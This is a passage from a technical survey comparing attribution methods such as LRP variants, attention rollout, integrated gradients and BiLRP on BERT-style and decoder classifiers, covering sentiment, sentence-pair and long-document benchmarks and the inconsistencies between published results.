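Some of the differences on SST may be noise. Using CP-LRP's rule in layers 2 to 12 gave a gap of 0.98, the largest of any combination. Using it in layer 1 as well cut the gap to 0.79, although using it in layer 1 alone had raised the gap from 0.83 to 0.87. The difference of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is small compared with that 0.19 drop, and the tables give no margins of error.

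### Why leave-one-out loses a removal test

On IMDB, ranking tokens by leave-one-out did worse on the deletion curve than either LRP variant, even though leave-one-out scores come directly from removing tokens. Its gap was 3.14, less than half that of either variant.

On IMDB, You and colleagues removed 16 neighbouring tokens at a time for the deletion curves, to save computation, but only one at a time to calculate leave-one-out effects. Removing a block that contains both *excellent* and *superb* can change the classifier's output even if removing either word alone does not.

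Redundancy can cause the same disagreement without blocks. Suppose a classifier's logit is 4 if a review contains *excellent* or *superb*, plus 1 if it contains *nice*. A second method divides the 4 equally between *excellent* and *superb*.

| Word | Leave-one-out effect | Score with equal division |
|---|---|---|
| *excellent* | 0 | 2 |
| *superb* | 0 | 2 |
| *nice* | 1 | 1 |
| *film* | 0 | 0 |
| *with* | 0 | 0 |

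The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Removing words in the order of the second column takes the logit from 5 to 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 1.2 over the five removals. The leave-one-out ranking puts *nice* first and ties the rest, so its average is between 1.6 and 3.2, depending on how the ties are broken. A lower average is better, so the method in the second column has the better deletion curve even though its scores are uncorrelated with leave-one-out.

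You and colleagues did not test whether redundancy explains their results, but the blocks cannot be the full explanation. On SST they removed tokens one at a time, and leave-one-out still did worse than both LRP variants when the most relevant tokens were removed first. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows that a map does not predict the effects of single removals, but it is not enough to call the map unfaithful.

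### Integrated gradients in different studies

Integrated gradients did worse than rollout in this comparison. On IMDB its gap was negative, so removing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. But in 2022 Ferrando and colleagues had found integrated gradients well ahead of rollout on both SST-2 and IMDB.

Kancharla also preferred integrated gradients in 2026, after inspecting maps from DistilBERT. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as *wonderful* and *engaging*, while rollout gave more weight to [CLS] and structural tokens. This is evidence of plausibility, but Ferrando and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because they come from removal tests.

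Integrated gradients scores depend on choices left to the user, including the blank input at the start of the path and the way the software combines the 768 entries for a token. Adding the entries keeps the sign, while taking the length of the vector discards it. Either choice could change the ranking. The cause of the disagreement remains open without a study that varies these choices on the same classifier.

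### An older LRP that loses to raw attention

LRP looks poor in a 2025 comparison by Han and colleagues. They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the tokens from reviews classified by BERT-base and calculated the area under the AOPC curve. This area should be high for "top first" and low for "bottom first".

| Method | SST-2, top first | SST-2, bottom first | IMDB, top first | IMDB, bottom first |
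|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| Attention rollout | 0.329 | 0.373 | 0.339 | 0.126 |
| Full LRP, older rules | 0.310 | 0.377 | 0.233 | 0.199 |
| Partial LRP | 0.400 | 0.237 | 0.364 | 0.134 |
| TransAtt | 0.432 | 0.215 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

Full LRP has a lower top-first score than raw attention on both datasets and on Amazon and Yelp reviews. On SST-2, removing its lowest-ranked tokens first did more damage than removing its highest-ranked tokens first. A random order would give about the same score in both directions, so neither full LRP nor rollout did better than chance on SST-2.

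Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the name, because this "full LRP" follows the older rules from 2017. Those rules seem to fail in the lower layers. In the table, continuing from the last layer, where partial LRP stops, down to the input words lowered the top-first score on all four review datasets, although it should have helped. On Amazon, for example, the score fell from 0.463 to 0.242.

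In a 2022 experiment, Ali and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of the rules by changing them while keeping the classifier and texts the same. They started from gradient × input, which is LRP without the repairs to attention and LayerNorm. In one test, they restored tokens to a text of [UNK] symbols, as in their experiment on hateful tweets. In the other, they replaced the least relevant tokens with [UNK] and measured the squared change in the logits.

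| Method | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | IMDB, restoring | SST-2, replacing (lower is better) | IMDB, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| Simplified TransAtt | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
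| CP-LRP | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

CP-LRP did best in both tests on all seven text datasets, which also included tweets and transcribed dialogue. Attention flow, which was feasible only on the short SST-2 texts, was about level with rollout there, with a restoring score of 0.711 and a replacing error of 2.52. Repairing attention alone sometimes made results worse, lowering the restoring score on IMDB from 0.920 to 0.911 and raising the replacing error on one dialogue dataset from 1.57 to 1.69. CP-LRP, which makes both repairs, beat gradient × input in every comparison.

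TransAtt beats full LRP with the 2017 rules, but CP-LRP beats TransAtt's simplified successor. Ali and colleagues tested only the successor, so these results don't show whether TransAtt itself is better than CP-LRP.

Differences in the propagation rules may not fully explain the conflicting results. Even gradient × input did much better than rollout in Ali and colleagues' tests, while full LRP did worse than rollout on SST-2 in Han and colleagues' table. The studies also differ in their classifiers, what replaces a missing token, and whether they measure logits or probabilities. None of them compared the 2017 rules with CP-LRP or AttnLRP on the same classifier, a test that would settle how much each difference matters.

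Neither raw attention nor rollout is consistently better than the other. In Han and colleagues' table, raw attention was ahead on SST-2 and the two were level on IMDB. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, rollout was ahead with BERT (0.300 to 0.268), but raw attention was far ahead with RoBERTa (0.352 to 0.181). With RoBERTa on SST-2, both methods did worse than a random order.

### Attention gradients in two papers

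Papers can also report different results for what looks like the same method. Qiang and colleagues, who introduced AttCAT, included two simple baselines, the gradients of the attention weights and the product of the weights and gradients. Han and colleagues included baselines with nearly the same names and descriptions, and took their baseline code from the AttCAT and TIS papers. TIS, another method in their comparison, scores tokens by masking groups of them. All figures below are AOPC values for BERT-base on SST-2.

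| Method | Qiang and colleagues, top first | Han and colleagues, top first | Han and colleagues, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.331 | 0.386 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.373 |
| TransAtt | 0.354 | 0.432 | 0.215 |
| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.461 | 0.205 |
| Attention gradients | 0.335 | 0.132 | 0.601 |
| Attention × gradients | 0.351 | 0.109 | 0.681 |

For the first four methods, Han and colleagues' values are 15 to 24 per cent higher and in the same order. A different way of averaging over removal rates could explain this. The values for the two gradient baselines are more than 60 per cent lower. These baselines were about level with TransAtt in 2022 but were by far the worst methods on SST-2 in 2025.

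In the bottom-first column, removing the tokens that attention × gradients ranked lowest reduced the probability by 0.681, more than removing Contrast-CAT's top tokens did (0.654). A useless ranking would do about equally badly in both directions, but this one did badly in only one, which suggests that it is informative but reversed. This could happen if the code used the gradient of the training loss, which usually has the opposite sign to the gradient of the logit.

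If the sign of the attention × gradients scores is wrong, reversing them would make the method match or beat Contrast-CAT in both removal orders on SST-2 and Amazon. It would do this without Contrast-CAT's 30 reference texts or its selection of maps by a deletion test. Only a rerun with the sign checked could confirm this result.

The two papers' log-odds scores are not comparable either. Qiang and colleagues report negative values, as expected for the logarithm of a falling probability. Han and colleagues give the same kind of formula, but all their values are positive. For each method, their AOPC and log-odds values add up to between about 0.8 and 0.9, as they would if the log-odds column showed the probability left after removal. If so, that column adds little independent evidence.

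### Decoder models used as classifiers

None of these studies compares rollout with LRP on a newer encoder such as ModernBERT. The 2026 comparisons mostly use decoders, which generate text but can also classify a review by predicting a word such as "positive".

Han and colleagues had already tried two decoders, GPT-2 and Llama-2. With Llama-2, raw attention and rollout had scores identical to three decimal places on all five datasets, which is implausible for two different calculations. In a decoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so all the weight in the first token's row falls on that token. Code that read this row, as it would for BERT's [CLS], would give the same map for both methods. That may be what happened, although it does not explain why the scores differed for GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. These figures are weak evidence about attention in decoders.

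Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradient scores on seven decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept only the highest-scoring 20 per cent of tokens and measured how much of the prediction was preserved. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the highest-scoring tokens did, so 50 per cent is chance.

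On SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 45 to 68 per cent across models. It beat gradients on every model, whereas Ali and colleagues found the reverse with gradient × input. Gradients often ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest, such as *a* instead of *gorgeous*. On IMDB, attention's win rate ranged from 44 per cent for GPT-2 to 95 per cent for a Qwen model, so testing only one of these models could have made attention look worse than chance or nearly perfect.

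The win rates also depend on whether the other tokens are deleted or replaced. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the explanation keeps *gorgeous* and *seductive*. It beats 92 per cent of the random sets if the other words are deleted, but only 68 per cent if they are replaced with words from other texts. On IMDB, win rates were usually higher with replacement. For Llama-3.2, attention's win rate rose from 71 per cent with deletion to 92 per cent with replacement, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

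*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies another source of misleading comparisons. Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score. If one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the test keeps 2.4 words on average. If another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it ranks them in the same order, but the test keeps only 0.6 words on average. The first method may then look better just because the model receives more of the text.

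Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, a power of 0.5 turns scores of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04 into 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which increases the average from 0.35 to 0.53 without changing the order. With this correction, no method dominated in the test that kept the important words of Llama and Mistral inputs.

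Huang and Chan also run their test in two ways, either letting the model recalculate its attention weights after the change or holding them at their original values. This distinction matters for LRP because CP-LRP treats the weights as constants, while leave-one-out lets them change. Huang and Chan did not test LRP, but running both versions on CP-LRP and AttnLRP could show how much of their disagreement comes from shifts in attention.

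*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on generative models, using 60 cases in which a model had failed a benchmark task. Changing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest fixed every failure, after an average of 1.7 tokens. Changing those ranked highest by CP-LRP also fixed every failure, after an average of 2.0 tokens, while plain gradients led to fixes in 96.7 per cent of cases, after an average of 3.7. As with BERT on IMDB, the results for the two LRP variants were much closer to each other than to those for plain gradients, although these were not sentiment tasks.

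## Comparisons on sentence pairs

When a label describes a relation between two texts, a word in one text is evidence only because of what the other contains, whereas a word such as *superb* in a film review can be evidence by itself. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) describes two standard sentence-pair tasks. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A common dataset is SNLI, with about 500,000 training pairs. In paraphrase identification, the classifier decides whether two questions have the same meaning. The usual dataset is QQP, with over 400,000 pairs.

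### One mismatch, three sets of scores

Two texts may differ only in a city, as in "refund in Paris" and "refund in Rome". The evidence is the mismatch between the two names. If the texts are statements about the same refund, they contradict each other, and removing either name ends the contradiction. If they are questions about how to get a refund, they are not duplicates, even after one name is removed, because a general question differs from a question about a specific city.

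The table gives logits for three simple classifiers. One detects contradictions by comparing the two cities. Another has learned separate cues: *Paris* in the first text and *Rome* in the second each add 4 to the logit for "contradiction", whatever the other text contains. The third detects non-duplicate questions by comparing the cities.

| Names left in the texts | Contradiction, by comparing | Contradiction, by separate cues | Not duplicates, by comparing |
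|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Paris* only | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| *Rome* only | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Neither | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Score for the pair | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The score for the pair is the same difference that Chen and colleagues calculated for *not* and *bad*. The two contradiction classifiers have the same leave-one-out map, although only one of them compares the cities and would also detect a mismatch between Berlin and Madrid. For the duplicate classifier, the map leaves both names uncoloured. One score per token cannot represent the mismatch in any of these cases, but the score for the pair distinguishes all three classifiers.

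Pair scores take more computation and are harder to read than single-token scores. Two texts of 20 and 10 tokens have 30 single tokens but 200 pairs with one token from each text. Calculating all the pair scores by removing tokens would take 231 runs of the model.

### QQP and MNLI in the AttCAT paper

Qiang and colleagues included two sentence-pair datasets, QQP and MNLI, in their 2022 comparison on BERT. MNLI is an inference dataset with the same three labels as SNLI. A higher AOPC and a lower log-odds score indicate a better explanation.

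| Method | QQP, AOPC | QQP, log-odds | MNLI, AOPC | MNLI, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.235 |
| Attention rollout | 0.139 | 0.262 | 0.151 | 0.321 |
| Partial LRP | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.231 |
| TransAtt | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.130 | 0.214 |
| Attention × gradients | 0.143 | 0.113 | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| AttCAT | 0.139 | 0.073 | 0.164 | 0.008 |

TransAtt had a higher AOPC than raw attention and rollout on all four review datasets, but this advantage disappears on sentence pairs. On QQP, all six methods are within 0.006 of each other. On MNLI, rollout scores higher than raw attention and partial LRP, and TransAtt comes last. The results include no random ranking for comparison and no margins of error, so the differences on QQP could easily be noise.

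The log-odds scores are also puzzling. They are positive for every method on both datasets, which means the predicted class's log probability rose on average when the top-scored words were missing. But the AOPC values show that the probability itself fell.

Averaging cannot explain this. The predicted class starts with a probability of at least 1/2 in a two-class task and at least 1/3 in a three-class task. If both measures used the same altered texts, falls as large as those in the table would therefore make the average log ratio about −0.13 or lower on QQP and −0.07 or lower on MNLI.

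According to the paper's formulas, Qiang and colleagues delete words for AOPC but replace them with [PAD] for log-odds. The two operations could have opposite effects on a pair. Deleting *Paris* from one question leaves it shorter than the other, while putting [PAD] into both questions gives them a new token in common. This is an inference, and it requires [PAD] to affect pair classifiers differently from review classifiers, because the same two operations gave negative log-odds on all four review datasets. An error in the code is also possible. If the sign of the log-odds were reversed on the two sentence-pair datasets, AttCAT would go from the best method on that measure to the worst.

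### A second comparison

Song and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024, also with BERT-base. They defined both measures with the same masked texts, and their log-odds scores were negative, as expected. This fits the [PAD] explanation but does not prove it, because their code and data also differed. They used only the QQP pairs labelled as duplicates.

| Method | MNLI, AOPC | MNLI, log-odds | QQP duplicates, AOPC | QQP duplicates, log-odds |
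|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.135 | −0.399 | 0.447 | −5.828 |
| Attention rollout | 0.137 | −0.396 | 0.437 | −5.489 |
| Full LRP | 0.131 | −0.395 | 0.438 | −5.745 |
| Partial LRP | 0.136 | −0.401 | 0.445 | −5.718 |
| Simplified TransAtt | 0.144 | −0.421 | 0.447 | −5.923 |
| AttCAT | 0.138 | −0.419 | 0.447 | −5.897 |
| Song and colleagues' method | 0.148 | −0.445 | 0.451 | −6.001 |

The differences are small again. AttCAT, which led on MNLI in 2022, is now behind the simplified TransAtt and level with rollout. Song and colleagues' own method comes first by a small margin. It uses only selected attention heads, and a random selection of the same number of heads scored 0.142 on MNLI and 0.448 on QQP. Their full LRP passes on only positive contributions, so its result is not evidence about CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

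The AOPC values for QQP are about three times those of Qiang and colleagues, possibly because of the restriction to duplicates. Removing an important word from one of two duplicate questions stops them being duplicates, but questions that already differ usually still differ after a removal. If removal lowered the probability by 0.447 for duplicates and not at all for other pairs, a test set with one-third duplicates would have an average AOPC of 0.15, close to the 0.143 that Qiang and colleagues reported in 2022. Reporting the two classes separately would test this explanation.

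It would also explain why the methods are so hard to tell apart, since the removal test would have little power to separate good scores from bad ones. If removing almost any content word breaks a match, even a poor ranking of the words produces a large drop. Pairs classified as "not duplicates" have the opposite problem, because even a good ranking produces only a small drop if almost no single removal changes the prediction.

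### What newer studies add

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare CP-LRP or AttnLRP with rollout on sentence-pair classifiers. The nearest evidence comes from question answering, where the input also has two parts, a question and other text. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, AttnLRP scored 0.565 on a measure of how well the scores pick out marked tokens, compared with 0.147 for rollout and 0.113 for random scores. It also did much better than rollout on two measures based on removing tokens. A similar advantage on entailment is plausible but not established, because these results are for language models that generate an answer, not for classifiers.

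Newer evidence on raw attention for sentence pairs comes from decoders. Basu and Chakraborty included e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. With deletion, attention's win rate against random sets of tokens ranged from 64 to 86 per cent across the seven models on e-SNLI, compared with 45 to 68 per cent on SST-2.

Attention's apparent success sometimes depended on how words were removed. For Llama-3.2, its win rate fell from 86 per cent with deletion to 43 per cent when words from other texts replaced the removed ones. The gradient win rate for the same model barely changed, from 84 to 83 per cent. Replacement words can create new matches and mismatches between the two texts, but that alone does not explain why only attention's win rate fell so sharply. The evidence for attention is firmer for a Qwen model, where its win rate was about 77 per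 cent with either method.

### Scores for attention between two tokens

An attention weight already belongs to a pair of positions, so it is a natural starting point for pair scores. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, measure how much each weight contributes to the output. They treat the output $F$ as a function of one layer's attention weights $A$, and increase all of these weights together from zero to their actual values. For head $h$, the scores are

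$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ goes from 0 (no attention) to 1 (the actual weights). This is integrated gradients applied to attention weights instead of input vectors. In practice, Hao and colleagues average the gradient over 20 steps, which takes about a second for 128 tokens on an older data-centre graphics card.

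The integral matters when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is four times a weight until the output reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the weight is 0.5, the gradient is zero, so weight × gradient gives a score of zero. Along the path from zero to 0.5, the gradient is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 2. Multiplying this average by the weight gives a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the whole output. A weight that never affects the output gets a score of zero, however large the weight is.

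[SEP], which appears twice in every BERT sentence pair, seems to act as an attention sink. In an MNLI example that BERT labelled a contradiction, one head had large attention weights between [SEP] and other tokens, but these connections got low attribution scores. The highest scores went to connections between *don't* in one sentence and *I know* in the other. The example covers only one head, but it agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the vectors at [SEP] are short.

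When Hao and colleagues tested the scores by switching off the two highest-scoring heads in every layer, accuracy fell drastically, while keeping only those two preserved nearly 97 per cent. But they used each text's correct label to choose the heads, so the choice carried information about the answer. In a fairer test, they ranked the heads once, using 200 separate examples. With 10 per cent of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60 per cent, against about 40 per cent for an established ranking based on weights and gradients. Guessing among MNLI's three classes would give about 33 per cent.

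The most important heads were largely the same for MNLI and two other datasets about entailment or paraphrase, but different for film reviews. The important connections grew steadily longer from layer to layer on reviews, whereas on MNLI they were short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longest in the top three. Hao and colleagues conclude that BERT first encodes each sentence and then matches the two. A method of combining heads and layers that works on reviews may therefore fail on sentence pairs.

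The method does not fully solve the mixing problem, because its scores connect positions, not words. The path also starts from an artificial point, with all attention weights at zero, whereas the weights in a working model always add up to 1.

### BiLRP for similarity models

Many systems for search and duplicate detection do not read the two texts together. They encode each text separately as a vector, called an embedding, and use the dot product of the two vectors as the similarity. BiLRP explains such a model by giving a share of the similarity to every pair of tokens. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it for images, and Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, applied it to text. If $\phi_m(x)$ is entry $m$ of the embedding of text $x$, and the embedding has $h$ entries, then

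$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x')$$

The method runs LRP once for each entry of each embedding, then multiplies every token's relevance in one text by every token's relevance in the other, an operation written $\otimes$. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains that this amounts to a product of two matrices, one from each encoder.

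For a small example, suppose that embeddings have two entries, one for the topic and one for the city. *Refund* contributes (3, 0), *Paris* (1, 2) and *Rome* (1, −2). The two texts then have embeddings of (4, 2) and (4, −2), and their similarity is 16 − 4 = 12. The pair scores are:

| | *refund* | *Rome* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *refund* | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| *Paris* | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

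The mismatch between *Paris* and *Rome* lowers the similarity by 3. But each name also raises it by 3 through its connection to *refund*, so each name's total is zero. A map with one score per token would leave both names blank.

To test BiLRP on text, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT-based model to count matching nouns in two sentences, so that they would know which word pairs should matter. On test sentence pairs, the model's counts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. The average cosine similarity between the expected word pairs and the explanation was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for the similarity of the individual token vectors, and 0.62 for a pairwise version of gradient × input. BiLRP uses the repairs from CP-LRP for attention and LayerNorm, which seem to help with pairs as they did with single tokens. BiLRP's score may fall short of 1 partly because the model's counts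 were not perfect.

They also restored tokens in order of relevance and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP did best across models and datasets. But they had summed the pair scores into one score per token, so this test does not show that BiLRP connected the right words.

In a BERT model without fine-tuning, which embedded each sentence as the average of all its final token vectors, the token pair with the most positive relevance over 1,379 sentence pairs was [SEP] with [SEP]. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result because the models use [SEP] differently. In a [CLS] classifier, [SEP] can affect the logit only through attention, whereas an average of all the vectors includes it directly for every sentence. The [SEP] pair was much less prominent in SBERT, a model fine-tuned for similarity, which also agreed far better with human similarity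 ratings (a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.47). A high score for [SEP] can therefore be accurate even when the model itself measures similarity poorly.

BiLRP cannot explain the BERT classifiers on QQP and MNLI, because they read both texts in one sequence and do not end in a dot product. It is also slow. An embedding with 768 entries requires 1,536 backward passes, which took about two minutes per pair. However, a system can store the results for a sentence and reuse them.

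### Whether pair scores are more faithful

Scores for pairs can express more than scores for tokens, but they can still be wrong. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared scores for tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. It used two models, BERT and BART (a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder), on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset. It based each type of score on attention, Shapley values or integrated gradients, so there were 12 combinations of model, dataset and method to compare.

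Single-token scores had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve cases, and token pairs had the best in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven cases and single tokens in three. Token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly did worse than random on comprehensiveness. Phrase pairs were the most useful for training a second model to predict the first model's output, improving the second model's F1 by up to 7.9 points.

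To make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues removed or kept the same number of tokens for each type of explanation. This turns a list of pairs into a set of tokens before the test. An explanation that connects *Paris* to *Rome* and one that connects both *Paris* and *Rome* to *refund* might then differ by one token, or not at all if both lists are longer. The results therefore show which words each type includes, but not whether it connects them correctly. Testing the relation would require removing two tokens separately and together, as in the table of three classifiers.

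### Classifiers that read only the hypothesis

An inference classifier may not use the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. One e-SNLI pair, labelled "contradiction", has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". A person would probably mark *holds*, *stick* and *empty-handed* as the reason for the label. But if words such as *empty-handed* occurred mostly in contradictions in the training data, a classifier could learn to give the right label from the hypothesis alone.

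A faithful map of this classifier would colour *empty-handed* and leave the premise blank. A reader would think the explanation had failed, because the map shows no words that contradict each other. Its overlap with the person's marking (the number of words that both mark, divided by the number that either marks) would be 1/3. A map that also coloured *holds* and *stick* would score 1, even though it would hide the shortcut.

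Raw attention and rollout always give the premise some score, so they cannot produce the correct map for a classifier that ignores the premise completely. For such a classifier, leave-one-out effects would be zero for every word of the premise. A direct way to check whether a classifier ignores the premise is to keep the hypothesis and swap in premises from other pairs. If the prediction stays the same whatever the premise, the classifier is not comparing the texts.

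Hao and colleagues found signs of a related weakness. They took the words joined by the connections with the highest attribution scores in some pairs and inserted them into other pairs. For example, the connections *floods*–*ice* and *Iowa*–*Florida* had contributed most to a prediction of "contradiction", and adding these words to other pairs changed predictions of "neutral" and "entailment" to "contradiction". Adding another set, *with* and *math*, reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.9 to 0.8 per cent. They attribute these errors to a heavy reliance on word matching.

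These experiments confirm that the high-scoring words can influence predictions, but the drop in accuracy overstates the flaw. The paper's introduction places the added words in the premise, while its results section places them in the second text, which is normally the hypothesis. If the added words give the hypothesis a claim about math that the premise doesn't support, the hypothesis may no longer follow from the premise. The changed prediction would then be correct, but the test would count it as an error.

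### Human rationales on e-SNLI

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured plausibility and faithfulness on e-SNLI, where the average pair has 27 tokens and annotators marked about five. They trained five BERT classifiers and did not test rollout or LRP. They measured plausibility by mean average precision, which is high if the words the annotators marked come first in the ranking. They measured faithfulness by the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 as more of the top-ranked words are masked.

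| Scores | Agreement with rationales (higher is better) | Masking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 56.1 |
| Leave-one-out, with zero vectors | 0.537 | 55.2 |
| Gradient × input, average of entries | 0.356 | 57.0 |
| Gradient × input, vector length | 0.624 | 37.1 |

Gradient × input was the best method tested on both measures when a token's score was the length of the resulting vector, but it was about as bad as random on masking when the score was the average of the vector's entries. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. The loss of relevance at LayerNorm, which makes the signed entries nearly cancel, could also contribute. A result for gradient × input on sentence pairs therefore means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

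Leave-one-out agreed fairly well with the annotators but was hardly better than random on the masking test. As with the reviews, part of the reason may be that when only one word is removed, the remaining words can still support the prediction.

Agreement with people depended on what the classifier had learned. For networks with random weights, the agreement of gradient × input (by length) fell to 0.254, below that of random scores. But Basu and Chakraborty compared agreement and faithfulness text by text on e-SNLI, using about 400 pairs for each of three decoders, and found that one did not predict the other. The correlation between overlap with the rationales and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model, although samples of this size could have missed a correlation under about 0.14. A method can thus do well on both measures on average without its more convincing maps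 being more faithful.

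## Comparisons on long documents

Hospital discharge summaries and court cases often run to thousands of tokens. A classifier can handle such a text by truncating it, by splitting it into chunks and combining them with a second model, or by using sparse attention, in which most tokens attend only to their neighbours. This choice determines which tokens an attribution method can score.

| How the classifier reads the text | Raw attention | Attention rollout | LRP |
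|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Tokens before the cut | Tokens before the cut | Tokens before the cut |
| Chunks with a second model | One chunk at a time | All chunks, if each chunk has a weight | All chunks |
| Sparse attention, local last layer | Tokens near [CLS] | Tokens with a path to [CLS] | Tokens with a path to [CLS] |
| Sparse attention, global [CLS] in the last layer | All tokens | All tokens | All tokens |

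### Text the classifier never reads

*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2022) compared the three approaches on two tasks. The first was to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to intensive-care discharge summaries. The second was to identify, from European Court of Human Rights cases, the articles that a state had allegedly violated. The test documents averaged 2,737 and 2,532 tokens respectively, so BERT's 510 usable positions would cover about a fifth of a typical text. The table gives micro F1, which pools the decisions on all labels.

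| What the classifier reads | Discharge summaries | Human-rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 56.1 | 73.5 |
| 512 random tokens | 51.1 | 79.0 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens, sparse attention | 68.2 | 81.0 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens, in chunks | 69.5 | 81.1 |

On the court cases, the classifier did better with 512 randomly chosen tokens than with the first 512, so the opening of a case is a poor sample of its evidence. A map of attribution scores for the truncated classifier would leave about four-fifths of an average case blank. Text is left blank because the classifier never received it, whereas a score of zero means the classifier received the text but the method found no contribution from it. Readers can't tell these apart if the software shows both as white.

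Truncation also interferes with removal tests. If a researcher deletes a word before the software truncates the document, token 511 enters the input, and the measured effect includes the effect of adding that token. Replacing the word with [MASK] avoids this, as long as the replacement takes up the same number of tokens.

### Chunks and a second model

Dai and colleagues' chunk model runs RoBERTa on each chunk separately and keeps the final vector of the chunk's first token. Two more transformer layers exchange information between these vectors. Max-pooling then builds the document vector by taking the largest value of each entry across all chunks.

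Raw attention gives one map per chunk, and these maps are not comparable because the scores in each chunk add up to 1. If a 1,100-token document is split into chunks of 510, 510 and 80 tokens, the average score is about 0.002 in the long chunks and 0.0125 in the short one. Showing the three maps side by side would colour the end of the document most strongly, regardless of its content.

Rollout can correct this by multiplying each token's score by a weight for its chunk. If *superb* has a score of 0.02 in a chunk with weight 0.6, and *the* has 0.05 in a chunk with weight 0.1, the results are 0.012 and 0.005, so *superb* ranks above *the*. But max-pooling has no attention weights, so the user has to invent a chunk weight, such as the share of entries in which the chunk had the largest value. LRP doesn't need a chunk weight, because each entry of the document vector is a copy of one chunk's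 value. LRP can assign the entry's relevance to that chunk and then propagate it to the chunk's tokens.

One variant of the model does supply chunk weights. In label-wise attention, every class $\ell$ has a learned vector $u_\ell$, and its dot products with the chunk vectors $s_i$ pass through a softmax:

$$a_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(S^\top u_\ell),\qquad v_\ell=\sum_i a_{\ell,i}\,s_i$$

The classifier then scores each class $\ell$ from that class's document vector $v_\ell$. Starting rollout from $a_\ell$ would make the map depend on the class, at least in how it divides the total among chunks, but the scores would still never be negative. Label-wise attention raised the chunk model's micro F1 by 1.8 points on the discharge summaries and 0.1 on the court cases.

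Chunks often overlap so that a sentence at a boundary keeps its context. A token in the overlap occurs twice in the input and gets two scores. Under LRP, the two scores can be added because both are shares of the same logit. A removal test has to remove both copies of the token.

XLNet, an older transformer, splits long text into chunks and lets each chunk attend to stored vectors from earlier ones. In *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022) measured how much the early text still matters when the model makes its prediction. They calculated the size of the gradient at every token in 128 documents of 1,000 to 1,024 tokens from an entailment task. With chunks of 128 tokens, the last chunk had 53.4 per cent of the total gradient size and the first had less than 0.01 per cent. An equal division would give each chunk 12.5 per cent.

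A map of this model that assigns no relevance to the first page may therefore be accurate, or it may be a software artefact. XLNet normally blocks gradients at the stored vectors, so LRP code that relies on gradients would give every earlier chunk a score of exactly zero unless the block is switched off, as Qin and colleagues had to do.

### Windows and global tokens

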